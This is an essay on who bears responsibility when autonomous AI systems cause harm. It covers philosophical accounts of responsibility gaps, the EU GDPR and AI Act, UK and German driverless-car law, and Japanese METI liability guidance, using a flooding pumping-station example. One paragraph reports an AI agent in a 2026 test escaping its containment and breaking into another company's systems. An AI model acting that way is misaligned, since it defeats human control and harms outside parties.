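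Both studies used imagined crashes, and people may judge differently after hearing weeks of evidence. They also measured whom people blame, which is a poor guide to who deserves it. The drone experiment in *Don't blame me* suggested that overseers may feel less involved. An engineer could therefore face strong public blame for an event that she hardly regards as her doing.

### Meaningful human control

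The idea of *meaningful human control* comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. According to Methnani, Aler Tubella and colleagues (2021), in *Let Me Take Over*, it originally meant that humans decide when a weapon may use lethal force and bear responsibility for it. The word "meaningful" matters because a soldier who approves each strike may know too little about the target to make a real decision.

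The philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned the idea into two conditions in 2018. The *tracking* condition requires a system's behaviour to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, so that it would act differently if those reasons were different. The *tracing* condition requires that at least one person who designs or operates the system understands what it can do and is in a position to bear moral responsibility for it. In Methnani and colleagues' summary, this person must be aware of that responsibility and accept it.

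Neither condition requires a person to approve individual actions, so a system can meet both while its operators are asleep. A system can also fail both even if a person must click to approve every action.

Suppose the pump model orders a stop at 60 per cent in both clear weather and a cloudburst. The utility wants to protect its pumps, but in heavy rain it has a stronger reason to keep the town dry, even if that damages a worn bearing. The model's behaviour doesn't change with the weather, so it fails the tracking condition. Baum and colleagues discuss a distinction between reasons close to a single action and broader reasons such as plans and values. A self-driving car can brake and merge perfectly and still fail to track its passenger's plan to arrive safely rather than quickly. Similarly, the pump model responds to the state of the bearing but not to the purpose of the station.

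Adding a float switch would bring the station as a whole closer to tracking that purpose, even if the model stayed the same. A single misread sensor would not show that tracking had failed, because the condition concerns the system's behavior across many situations. But the condition doesn't specify whose reasons count. A model that saves the utility electricity by running fewer pumps may track the finance department's reasons very well and the householders' badly.

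The station may also fail the tracing condition, because none of the many people involved understands both the model and the station. The developer's staff understand the model but have never seen the town. The engineer knows which streets flood, but nobody has told her how often the model mistakes a loose sensor for a failing bearing. The manager who signed the contract understands neither the model nor the station. To meet the condition, the utility could appoint one person who knows the station, studies the test results and can refuse to connect the model to the breakers. Her appointment would be a formality if she lacked the time or authority to refuse.

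Methnani and colleagues recommend *variable autonomy*, in which a system's freedom to act can be increased or reduced while it runs. The pump model might act alone in dry weather and need a person's approval during a storm. That would improve tracking, but someone would have to be available to give approval whenever a storm came.

### Responsibility for goals, limits and deployment

One reply to Matthias is that responsibility moves to the people who set an AI system's goals and limits and decide where to use it. Baum and colleagues develop this reply for AI agents. They argue that whoever sets an agent's rules must answer for its actions even if she was not at fault, because she had an earlier chance to take precautions. They call this *strict moral answerability*. Answering means giving reasons to the people affected, which a person can be required to do without deserving blame.

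Baum and colleagues distinguish four kinds of failure, each of which points to a different place to look for responsibility. They can be illustrated at the pumping station:

- **Specification:** nobody wrote down that the model must not stop a pump in heavy rain.
- **Translation:** the manager stated the rule, but the software defined "heavy rain" wrongly.
- **Compliance:** the rule was in place, and the model stopped the pump anyway.
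- **Inspection:** the logs had shown false stops for weeks, and nobody had read them.

The account has to deal with moral luck. Two utilities might install the same model with the same settings, but only one might have a storm on the night a sensor comes loose, and homes flood as a result. Their managers took the same risk, so it seems unfair to blame only one of them for taking it, even though only one has to answer to householders whose homes were flooded.

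In *The risks of autonomous machines* (2023), Hindriks and Veluwenkamp deny that responsibility gaps exist. In their view, either nobody is to blame for the harm, or designers, manufacturers, regulators or others are indirectly to blame. They argue that people should worry instead about a *control gap*, which exists when a machine poses more risk than is morally acceptable because it has less control over its own behaviour than it should. A utility that accepts this view would spend less effort on deciding in advance whom to blame and more on fixing the sensor, changing the threshold and fitting a float switch.

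That is probably the better priority before an accident, but it leaves some questions open afterwards. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) divided the responsibility gap into four: gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility (the duty to prevent harm). Hindriks and Veluwenkamp's argument mainly concerns culpability. Even if nobody is culpable for the flood, householders may find nobody who can explain why the model was controlling the pumps, and the town council may have no official to question.

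### Human choices in five layers

*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) gives a fuller account of the earlier choices. Hilbert, who has given expert testimony in lawsuits about social media algorithms and AI, argues that people always choose the goal a machine-learning system begins with, then make further choices in four later layers. The table applies these five layers to the flood.

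| Layer | What people choose | Example at the pumping station |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | What the system optimises | The developer penalises missed failures more heavily than false alarms. |
| Training | Data and corrections | The developer's staff include few examples of loose sensors. |
| Deployment | Setting, audience and safeguards | The utility connects the model to the breakers and sets the threshold. |
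| Use | Instructions to the system | The engineer switches the model to automatic before going home. |
| Duty of care | Monitoring and correction | Nobody follows up two earlier false stops. |

At each layer, Hilbert asks whether the choice was someone's own intentional conduct, whether it caused the harm and made it foreseeable, and how large that person's share of responsibility is. The more specifically someone intended the result, the greater their responsibility. A manufacturer who makes a die that always lands on six has chosen every result, while one who makes a fair die has chosen only the probabilities but is still responsible for them. If five identical rolls in a row would cause damage, the manufacturer of the fair die can calculate that this will happen in about one in 1,296 series of five, and can warn users or change the design.

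A real incident from July 2026 fits the scheme well. During an internal OpenAI test, an AI agent escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The agent took roughly 17,600 actions over several days without a human directing each one. But DeBardeleben stresses that OpenAI had told the agent to pursue advanced hacking, weakened its refusals and relied on containment that failed. The flood is a harder case because nobody had given the pump model a task that resembled flooding a town.

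Hilbert holds that the chain of human intentions would break only if a system replaced all its goals with new ones that owed nothing to human input, which no existing system can do. But an unbroken chain doesn't show that anyone deserves blame, since every hammer also exists because somebody intended to make it. Hilbert avoids this problem by grading responsibility according to what people knew or should have known, which brings back Matthias's question about foresight. The two disagree mainly about what had to be foreseeable. Matthias asks whether anyone could have predicted the particular action, while Hilbert asks whether people could have foreseen that kind of harm.

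Hilbert's standard seems right for the pump model, because "a false stop in a storm" is specific enough to act on. It is less helpful for a general-purpose robot that stores leaking bleach beside the rice. The maker could foresee that the robot would sometimes misjudge a household hazard, but such a broad category gives little guidance on what to change.

The layers also leave out some of the physical work. The technician who fitted the loose sensor neither trained the model nor gave it instructions, yet her mistake started the chain of events. Even when such a chain exists, people may be unable to trace it. In Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center describes an agent that divides a task among thousands of other agents, so that no human can easily reconstruct who or what decided each step.

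### A claimed proof that accountability can be impossible

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, present a theorem according to which no fair division of responsibility exists for some groups of people and AI systems. They require a division to satisfy four axioms:

- **Attributability:** only those who had a causal effect on an outcome bear responsibility for it.
- **Foreseeability:** nobody's share exceeds the probability with which they could foresee the outcome, given what they knew and did.
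- **Non-vacuity:** at least one share is above some minimum.
- **Completeness:** the shares add up to 100 per cent.

The theorem applies only to groups with a feedback loop that contains both people and AI systems, where each member influences the next. Every AI system in the loop has a degree of autonomy between 0 and 1, calculated by multiplying how often it acts outside what its human supervisor would approve by how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. *A* is the lowest autonomy of any AI system in a loop, and *k* is the number of members in the smallest such loop.

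Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that no member can foresee certain outcomes of the loop with a probability above 1 − *A*, because part of what the AI systems will do is hidden from everyone else. By the foreseeability axiom, no share can then exceed 1 − *A*, so all the shares together cannot exceed *k*(1 − *A*). Completeness requires them to add up to 1. The two requirements conflict when

*A* > 1 − 1/*k*

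In a loop of three, the threshold is about 0.67. If *A* is 0.7, each member can bear at most 30 per cent of the responsibility, which leaves at least 10 per cent that nobody bears. More audits or explanations would help only if they reduced the AI systems' autonomy.

None of the paper's three worked examples crosses the threshold as first described. A hypothetical hospital has an autonomy of 0.175 and a trading firm 0.621, both below the threshold of 0.67. In the third, officials review AI output without feeding anything back in the same decision cycle, so there is no loop. The trading firm crosses the threshold only after Tibebu and Shemtaga raise its agents' autonomy. They also tested 3,000 randomly generated groups, but acknowledge that this checks only the model's internal consistency, not whether it describes real organisations.

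The foreseeability axiom is hard to accept. Suppose a man throws a brick off a roof, knowing it has a one in 100 chance of hitting someone, and it kills a passer-by. Under the axiom he bears at most 1 per cent of the responsibility, and nobody bears the rest. The axioms therefore conflict even when one person acts alone, without AI. In ordinary moral judgement, a low probability may make an act less reckless, but it doesn't leave 99 per cent of the responsibility for a death unassigned.

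The limit on foresight is also doubtful. An engineer who cannot predict any of a model's commands may still know that its mistakes cause a flood in nine storms out of ten. She can then foresee that a storm will probably lead to a flood, however independent the model's beliefs are of hers.

The theorem also covers only outcomes that people outside the loop have no causal effect on. In real organisations, the manager who connected the model and the developer who trained it do affect outcomes, and they are the people Baum and colleagues and Hilbert would ask about first. If the pump model runs alone while everyone sleeps, which is the situation that worried Matthias, no person is in the loop and the theorem doesn't apply.

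A plant where operators correct an AI system and the system adapts to their corrections would come closer to the threshold. Nobody could yet say with confidence whether it was above or below, because Tibebu and Shemtaga leave the measurement of autonomy in working systems to future research.

They also divide responsibility only among individual people and AI systems. They accept that the impossibility disappears if it is enough that the group as a whole caused the outcome. Organisations often work this way. A utility can apologise for a flood, explain it and change its procedures without first dividing all the responsibility among its staff, though it would still have to find out whether any of them was careless.

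## Laws that require human oversight or name who is responsible

Legislators can assign duties before any accident happens, without first deciding who would deserve blame for one. Some laws require a person to make a decision or to oversee the system that makes it. Others apply where nobody chooses each action, and name an organisation that is responsible for all of them.

### When a score counts as the decision

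Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

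The article covers only decisions that are about people and use personal data, so householders could not use it to challenge the stopping of pump 3. It can still apply to connected devices. If an insurer fits sensors in its customers' cars and a program refuses to renew the cover of anyone who brakes hard too often, that refusal is a decision about a person, and the insurer needs one of the three exceptions.

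The insurer might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign each refusal, or by buying the driving scores from another firm. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), limited the second method in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA judgment. A lender had refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after the German credit agency SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. SCHUFA told OQ her score and roughly how it calculated scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its customers made the actual decisions.

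The Court ruled that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if someone else "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into a contract. It relied on the German court's finding that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The Court reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, people in OQ's position could not get an explanation from anyone. The agency would not owe one because it had not taken the decision, and the bank could not give one because it generally did not know how the agency had arrived at the score. The Court also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person affected never invokes it.

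A commentary by Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about the banks. An agency's legal duties can therefore depend on how its customers behave. The Court gave no percentage for "strongly", and the refusal rate alone is a poor measure of it. Suppose one loan officer investigates 100 low scores for an hour each and refuses 97 of the applicants, while another refuses all 100 without reading the files. Their refusal rates are almost the same, but only the first officer made any decisions. A bank could document the difference by recording what else its staff examined and how often that information changed the result. Guidelines that EU data protection authorities adopted in 2018 support this approach, since they require the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision.

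In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of cases in which automated decisions are allowed. The campaign group EDRi (2026) objected that this would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. In March 2026, EDRi welcomed a compromise text from the Council, which represents the member states, because it appeared to drop the change (*Assessment of the first draft*, 2026). The Council agreed its negotiating position in October. Talks can begin once the European Parliament has settled its own, according to White in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

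### Oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers equipment as well as decisions about people, but it requires human oversight only for AI systems it classifies as high-risk. Some systems are high-risk because of how they are used, for example in recruitment, in credit scoring or as safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Others are high-risk because they are part of a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a lift or a medical device.

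Article 14 is addressed to the provider, the company that develops the system or puts its name on it. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. If the pumping station supplied drinking water and its model were high-risk, the engineer would have to be able to:

- understand the model's abilities and limits well enough to notice when something is wrong, for example if it flags three healthy pumps in an hour;
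- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly, including what an estimate of 70 per cent means;
- decide not to use the model, or override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the model with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Article 14 does not require the overseer to approve each action. Oversight must be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context, so a closed loop can be lawful if somebody can watch it and step in. The article requires approval before action only when a system identifies people remotely, for instance from camera images of a crowd. In that case, the deployer may not act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

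Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and tell workers before using it in their workplace. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. The fine for a breach can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. If a utility's named overseer is 25 minutes away from a basin that overflows in eight minutes, the utility would find it hard to argue that it had given her the necessary support.

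These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from August 2026 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and on 2 August 2028 for those that are high-risk because they are part of a product.

Many systems will be exempt even then. If a supplier sells the first unit of a model before the relevant date, it can keep selling identical units without meeting the requirements, and the Act's high-risk rules will not bind the buyers either. The exemption lasts until the supplier significantly changes the design, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The amendment leaves unclear whether daily retraining, like that of the AI at the Trane sites, counts as a significant design change.

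It is also uncertain which industrial systems are high-risk. Under the amended definition, a component is a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure endangers them. According to the amendment's preamble, AI meant solely for tasks such as optimisation or automation does not have a safety purpose. A supplier could therefore describe its pump model as a tool for cutting repair costs, but a regulator could reply that the model's failure endangers property. The town's actual station probably falls outside the list of high-risk uses because it removes rainwater and supplies no water to anyone, so this dispute may never arise there, even though mistakes at the station can flood homes.

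Nannini and colleagues note that the EU AI Act does not define "agent", and that the EU's AI Office had published no guidance on agents by early 2026. The Act still covers agents as AI systems. When an agent is built on another company's model, the Act regulates both the model and the system built on it, and gives their providers different duties. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways that nobody can trace.

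### Why robots follow different rules

The 2026 amendment moved machinery to the part of the AI Act that already covered cars and aircraft, where Articles 14 and 26 do not apply directly. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that the EU's Machinery Regulation is now the main law for a warehouse robot whose AI keeps it from hitting people.

That regulation applies from 20 January 2027. It requires an independent body to assess machine-learning safety components whose behaviour evolves, and machines with such components built in. This requirement does not apply if a robot's route planner learns but an ordinary laser scanner triggers its protective stop. Manufacturers therefore have a legal as well as a technical reason to keep the safety function separate from the AI.

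The control system of a machine designed to act with some autonomy must also not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times. The manufacturer must make it possible to record data on safety-related decisions and keep them for a year. These rules are easier to apply to a truck that carries pallets between marked points than to a humanoid sold to do "household chores", because a task defined that broadly excludes very little.

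The regulation provides for a human supervisor with narrow powers over mobile machines that drive themselves. Where a supervisory function is relevant, the machine must not operate unless that function is active. The function must give the supervisor a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation and warn her of dangers that need her intervention. She can stop the machine, start it or move it to a safe position, but only while she can see it and its working area, directly or through cameras. The regulation does not limit how many machines one person may supervise, so it does not rule out queues like those that formed when hundreds of robotaxis needed help at once.

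By August 2028, the Commission must add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation that match those of the AI Act. The provisions to be matched include Article 14, which will require a robot's manufacturer to make human oversight possible, and articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. They do not include Article 26, so they do not oblige a warehouse that uses the robot to assign a competent person with the authority to intervene. General EU law on workplace safety still requires employers to provide safe equipment and train the staff who use it. The AI Act's deployer duties also still apply if the system is high-risk because of its use, for example if it assigns tasks to workers based on their individual behaviour.

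Until standards for AI in machinery exist, manufacturers may rely on the standards written for the AI Act, though these have also been late. In May 2026, before the amendment became law, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advised manufacturers to avoid liability by carrying out risk assessments anyway, based on current technical standards and scientific knowledge.

### Blaming the overseer for failures she could not prevent

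Under Article 14, human oversight should prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Chiodo and colleagues object that an overseer might have to be superhuman to achieve this. For example, a loan officer who receives only a probability cannot tell whether the calculation behind it discriminates against the applicant. They fear that when oversight fails, courts will hold the overseer liable because she appeared to have the final say.

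Their main example is a crash in Arizona in March 2018, in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian crossing the road. The car's software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. For the next 4.1 seconds it classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, because its developers had not programmed it to recognise pedestrians outside crossings. It predicted a collision 1.5 seconds before impact but warned the safety driver only 0.2 seconds before. The driver took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact.

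In driving experiments, people took 2.72 seconds on average to take over, so the warning came too late to help. But the safety driver was supposed to watch the road without waiting for a warning, and she had been looking down, allegedly at her phone. Had she been watching, she might have had about twice the average takeover time. She might therefore have been able to prevent the crash, so calling her a scapegoat is too simple. But Uber had given her nothing to do for 19 minutes except watch the road and hold her hands near the wheel without touching it, and US investigators criticised the company's safety culture. Prosecutors did not charge Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

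Defenders of the EU's approach can reply that it puts the duties on organisations. Article 14 binds the provider and Article 26 the deployer, and neither imposes a fine on the employee who watches the screen. Chiodo and colleagues accept that this partly solves the problem. The rules could even help overseers defend themselves. If the car had fallen under Articles 14 and 26, its overseer could have pointed to a warning that came too late to use and a job that nobody could do attentively for hours.

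The AI Act does not replace national criminal law or the law of negligence, so a prosecutor can still charge the overseer, and a court can find her careless even if her employer also broke Article 26. Written duties also make it easier for an employer to show that it trained her, gave her authority and told her about automation bias, which may make the failure look like hers alone. She can therefore still become what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, blamed for a failure she had little control over, even though the Act never mentions her liability. Much will depend on whether regulators test if the overseer could have intervened in time, or only check that the deployer named one.

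Chiodo and colleagues want legislators to require that the human at least choose between real options, rather than only have a chance to stop the system, and ideally contribute throughout the process. That may work for loan decisions, but a safety driver does not have time to work through a decision with the car's software in the five seconds before it hits a pedestrian.

### Naming a body to answer for the driving

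Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government authorise cars to drive themselves while nobody controls them or watches the road ready to intervene at once. Before authorising a vehicle, the government must be satisfied that it can travel safely and legally in this way.

Each authorised vehicle must have an *authorised self-driving entity*, typically the manufacturer or software developer. The entity has general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle continues to drive safely and legally. It must be of good repute and have enough money and competence to do the job. Regulators can fine it, order it to correct faults, or suspend or withdraw the authorisation. The entity commits a crime if it gives regulators false safety information or withholds information they need, and the penalties are heavier if a death or serious injury results.

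Some vehicles will need a *user-in-charge*, a person in the driving seat who can take control but isn't driving. While the car drives itself, she cannot be prosecuted for offences that arise from the way it drives, such as speeding or running a red light. This immunity ends if the car signals her to take over and she doesn't do so in the time allowed. The signal must give her enough time to prepare, and the car must be able to deal safely with a failure to respond. She is still responsible for duties other than the driving itself, such as having insurance and making sure that children wear seat belts.

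Other vehicles will carry only passengers, or nobody. A licensed *operator* has general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems during their journeys. If a robotaxi stopped in front of a fire station, the operator would have to deal with it, and the authorised entity would have to find out why the car stopped there. The same company can fill both roles. If two companies do, each may blame the other when a car obstructs traffic partly because of its software and partly because remote staff responded late.

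Germany has allowed driverless vehicles in approved areas since 2021, but its law requires a *technical supervisor*, a natural person who can deactivate the vehicle and approve manoeuvres it proposes. The supervisor doesn't have to watch the vehicle continuously. For example, if a broken-down lorry blocks the lane and the car could pass it only by crossing a solid line, the car must stop in a safe state and propose a way round, and the supervisor decides whether to allow it. The car must not carry out a manoeuvre that would endanger people, even if the supervisor orders it.

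Under German law, the vehicle's keeper, usually the company that runs it, must maintain the vehicle and ensure that someone performs the supervisor's tasks. The manufacturer must assess the risks and show that the vehicle meets the technical requirements. The supervisor does not have to make split-second decisions, but the decisions she does have to make can pile up, as requests to Waymo's staff did in the San Francisco blackout.

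### London's robotaxis and the person behind the wheel

On 3 September 2026, Uber and the British company Wayve began offering rides in London in electric Fords that Wayve's software drives, with a licensed safety driver behind the wheel. In a demonstration two days earlier, a safety driver briefly took control at an intersection near Big Ben, according to The Straits Times' *Uber, Wayve launch London's first robotaxi service*. *Uber and Wayve begin supervised autonomous rides in London* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that London's transport authority approved up to 15 cars for a one-year trial. The companies need separate approval to run the cars without a safety driver.

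Someone in the driving seat of such a car must watch the road and be ready to intervene immediately. She therefore lacks the immunity that the 2024 Act gives a user-in-charge, which applies only when the car doesn't need anyone to do this. She can be prosecuted for careless driving much as an ordinary driver can, even if the software chose the manoeuvre.

The safety driver's presence can also affect the rights of people the car injures. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, an insurer must compensate the victims of a car that was driving itself, without proof that anyone was negligent. The car counts as driving itself only if nobody controls it and nobody needs to monitor it. The law firm Anthony Gold's *Who Is Liable When A Robotaxi Crashes In Britain?* (2026) concludes that the safety driver's role appears to exclude the London cars from this rule, although whether the rule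 applies depends on how the car is operating and what the driver's duties are, not just on whether someone is in the seat.

| Arrangement | What the person does | Who answers for the driving |
|---|---|---|
| London trial, 2026 | Watches the road and can take the wheel at any moment | Probably the safety driver, as in an ordinary car |
| UK 2024 Act, user-in-charge | Sits in the driving seat and takes over when asked | The authorised entity, until the time for taking over runs out |
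| UK 2024 Act, no user-in-charge | Travels as a passenger, if anyone is on board | The authorised entity, with the operator responsible for handling problems |
| German law | Approves unusual manoeuvres remotely and can deactivate the car | The keeper and the manufacturer, with the technical supervisor answering for her own tasks |

The rules that apply when a self-driving car hits a cyclist could therefore depend on whether it has a safety driver, even if the car and software are the same. The police would first ask what the safety driver was looking at, or investigate the companies if there wasn't one. This gives companies a dubious reason to keep safety drivers for longer than safety requires, but removing them early to clarify the law would be worse, since they sometimes need to take the wheel. Parliament could instead extend the insurer's duty to supervised trials, which would keep the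 safety driver in place and spare victims a dispute about whether the car was driving itself.

The arrangement is meant to be temporary. Anthony Gold expects the full regulations under the 2024 Act in late 2027. Until then, passengers in London are riding in cars that may not legally count as self-driving, although the public calls them that.

### Deciding the scope instead of every output

Japan's government has set out a looser principle. The Artificial Intelligence Strategic Headquarters' *Guideline for Ensuring the Appropriateness of Research & Development and Utilization* (December 2025) advises that a human should make the final decision on the "scope and conditions" of using AI, without asking for a human decision on every output. It also asks citizens who use information from AI to make decisions under human judgement and responsibility. The guideline is based on Japan's AI law of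 2025 but relies on voluntary efforts, so ignoring it carries no penalty of its own.

Suppose a bank's directors decide that a program may refuse loans below €5,000 to anyone with a low credit score. This fits the Japanese principle, because humans have chosen the scope and conditions. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, however, each refusal would still be a solely automated decision, and the bank would need one of the three exceptions. An applicant who is wrongly refused gains little from knowing that the board approved the policy, so there are good reasons to give her a right to human review of her case.

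For physical equipment, the Japanese principle is often the only practical one. Nobody could consider each of the pump model's predictions, but a manager can decide whether the model may operate the breakers. If the utility reviews that decision once a year, each decision covers about 2.1 million predictions, so the manager has to consider the conditions far more carefully than she would a single stop, including how many false stops a storm is likely to cause.

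The guideline does not specify who should decide, how detailed the conditions must be or how often to review them. A manager could satisfy its wording by approving "the use of AI to run the station", which would leave almost everything to the model. A more useful approval would let the model stop a pump only in dry weather, require a working float switch, and lapse if anyone changes the motor starters. It could also expire every autumn, after which the model would go back to only giving advice until someone reviews its record and signs again.

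## Who compensates the injured, and what must be proved

A manager who approves the scope of an AI system's use does not, by doing so, agree to pay for the damage it causes. If the model wrongly stops pump 3 and a cellar floods, the householder has to find someone with a legal duty to compensate her and prove the facts that create that duty. She usually has two options. In a *negligence* claim, she must show that someone caused the damage by failing to take reasonable care. In a *product liability* claim, she must show that a defective product caused the damage. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, and the manufacturer has to pay for the damage even if it was careful.

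Negligence is the harder of the two to apply to autonomous action. Courts are used to asking whether a person acted carelessly, but when a model stops a pump at night, there may be no human decision to examine.

### Two classes of AI in Japanese guidance

Japan's economy ministry, METI, published guidance on this problem in April 2026. Few courts had ruled on harm caused by AI, and METI reports that the lack of legal clarity made companies hesitate to develop or adopt AI. A study group of legal and technical experts worked out how existing Japanese law would probably apply to hypothetical accidents. The guidance creates no new rules, and courts are free to decide differently.

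METI divides AI into two classes by how people use it. *Assistive/supportive* AI only helps a person who makes the final judgement. *Dependable/substitutive* AI replaces some of that judgement, and its provider intends users to rely on it.

For the first class, a court would judge the user's final decision as if no AI had been involved. In one of METI's cases, a delivery driver is running late, and his route-planning AI directs him down a narrow road in bad condition. He hesitates but follows the route, then runs off the road and damages a customer's goods. METI thinks he was probably negligent because the danger was easy to see, and his negligence would make his employer liable too. The AI's developer probably owes nothing, since it had explained that drivers must check the road themselves. In 2018, a court in Fukushima reasoned similarly about a driver who had scratched his car on an overgrown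 road that his navigation system had recommended.

This standard makes no allowance for automation bias, but METI makes an exception for flaws that nobody could see in a single output. METI's *AI利活用における民事責任の解釈適用に関する手引き* (2026), a summary of the guidance, gives the example of a tenant-screening AI that is biased against women. A letting agent who sees one low score cannot tell whether bias caused it, so he may instead have to check beforehand whether the model is fair as a whole. The developer may have to reduce the bias and explain any that remains.

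For the second class, the user's duty to judge each case properly becomes a duty to build a sound work process around the AI and run it with as little risk as reasonably possible. A user who has done both does not have to find and correct every wrong output.

At the pumping station, a court would therefore ask a different question once the utility connects the model to the breakers. While the model only gives advice, the court would ask whether the engineer was careless to accept a recommendation to stop the pumps in heavy rain. Once the model controls the breakers, the court would ask whether the utility had tested it on old storms, arranged for someone to check the sensors, fitted a float switch and followed up earlier false stops. It would matter that the engineer was asleep only if a sound process needed her awake.

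### When it is reasonable to rely on the machine

An AI system must pass two tests set by METI to belong in the second class; a deployer cannot put it there just by letting it act alone. Under the *necessity* test, the AI must bring benefits that would be hard to achieve if a person judged each case, for example because there are too many cases or nobody is available when they arise. Under the *accuracy and safety* test, it must work at least as well as a reasonable person doing the same job. If a system fails either test, its user may still have a duty to involve a person.

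The pump model would probably pass the first test, since it makes too many predictions for anyone to consider each one. The second is harder, because a model can do better on average but worse in the cases that matter most. Suppose the model makes 40 wrong decisions a year and engineers used to make 60, but ten of the model's errors occur in heavy rain, compared with two of the engineers' errors. METI judges the whole process, so the utility could still rely on the model if it brought in a person or another system for storms and the station as a whole worked at least as safely as before.

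METI expects the standard of comparison to change once reliable automated systems are common. Courts may then compare an AI with other machines of its type instead of with a person. A deployer could be negligent for choosing a worse model, even if that model outperforms the deployer's own staff.

This approach builds on two judgments of Japan's Supreme Court about unauthorized withdrawals from cash machines, where no bank employee had considered the payments. In 1993, the Court upheld a contract term that freed a bank from liability when the card was genuine and the PIN correct. The card's magnetic strip contained the PIN, and someone with reasonable computer skills could decode it with a shop-bought card reader, but the Court did not think this insecure enough to invalidate the term. In 2003, the Court held that a bank is free of negligence only if it manages the whole system to prevent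 such withdrawals as far as it can, which includes telling depositors clearly that withdrawals by machine are possible.

METI acknowledges that neither judgment concerns tort law, which covers harm between people who need not have a contract. This matters because a depositor chose the bank and could read its terms, whereas a householder near a pumping station agreed to nothing. A cash machine also applies a fixed rule to a card and a number, so it is easier to show that a bank managed it properly than to show the same for a model whose errors nobody can list in advance.

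### Five accidents with one warehouse robot

METI's most detailed case is a 300-kilogram warehouse robot that carries up to 500 kilograms at walking speed. The deployer assessed the risks before buying several. METI thinks the robots' navigation could belong to the second class, because the robots can keep working at night, when staff are hard to find, and may be at least as safe as forklifts within the limits set by the risk assessment.

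In the first four accidents, the robot hits a worker. Japan's workers' accident insurance covers some of his losses, such as medical expenses, so the dispute is about the rest. In the fifth, a fire destroys the deployer's cargo.

| Cause | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|
| A bug makes the robot brake too late | The manufacturer |
| The deployer has not cleaned the robot | The deployer, if the manufacturer gave proper instructions and built in a warning |
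| A worker with a ladder steps in front of the robot | The deployer, if it should have paused the robots; otherwise the worker |
| An update introduces a braking bug | The manufacturer, though the legal basis is disputed |
| A language model gives dangerous advice about a battery | The manufacturer and the deployer, in shares that depend on how people were meant to use the advice |

In the first accident, the worker walks into the robot's path from the right. Because of a software bug, the robot calculates too short a stopping distance and brakes too late. METI would ask whether a reasonable alternative design could have prevented the collision, and software without the bug would have. METI does not consider every bug a defect, but this one disabled a basic safety function. The deployer could hardly have planned for that, so METI would not expect a court to find that the deployer had failed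 in its duty to keep employees safe.

In the second accident, dirt has made the sensors less sensitive, and the robot detects a worker too late. The manufacturer had explained this risk and how to clean the robot. But it could foresee that some customers would neglect the cleaning, so METI asks whether the robot had a fail-safe, such as a warning when the sensors deteriorate. If the robot had one, the manufacturer is unlikely to be liable, and the deployer may have breached its duty to its employees. If not, both could be liable. Japanese law can then make them *jointly and severally* liable, so the worker can claim the full amount from either, and the two companies settle their shares between themselves.

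In the third accident, a worker is carrying a large stepladder sideways on his shoulder to deal with a temporary problem. The robot's camera software does not recognise the unusual shape as a person, so the robot neither warns him nor slows down. When he suddenly steps in front of it, the protective stop works but comes too late. METI thinks the manufacturer is probably not liable, since it had explained this weakness and provided the protective stop as a backup. A forklift driver might well have hit him too. The deployer may be liable because it could have paused the robots while staff dealt with the problem.

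If the worker was careless, for example by ignoring the site's procedures, a court can reduce his compensation. With losses of ¥10 million and a 30 per cent reduction, he would receive ¥7 million. If neither company is at fault, he bears any losses the insurance does not cover.

The fourth accident resembles the first, except that the bug arrived in an update after delivery. The worker can sue the manufacturer for negligence, but he has to prove what it should have foreseen and done, and the manufacturer and the deployer hold the relevant documents. A product liability claim would not require him to prove negligence, but Japanese courts usually judge a defect as of the time of delivery, and this robot had no defect then.

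METI's study group could not agree on whether product liability covers a bug introduced by an update after delivery. One view is that it does only if the robot already had a fault at delivery that made the update necessary. The other is that it does because everyone expected updates when the manufacturer delivered the robot. The second view seems fairer. Under the first, an injured worker could have a claim if the manufacturer introduced the bug the day before delivery but not if it did so the day after, although the manufacturer wrote and installed the faulty software in both cases.

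### One piece of advice, judged under both classes

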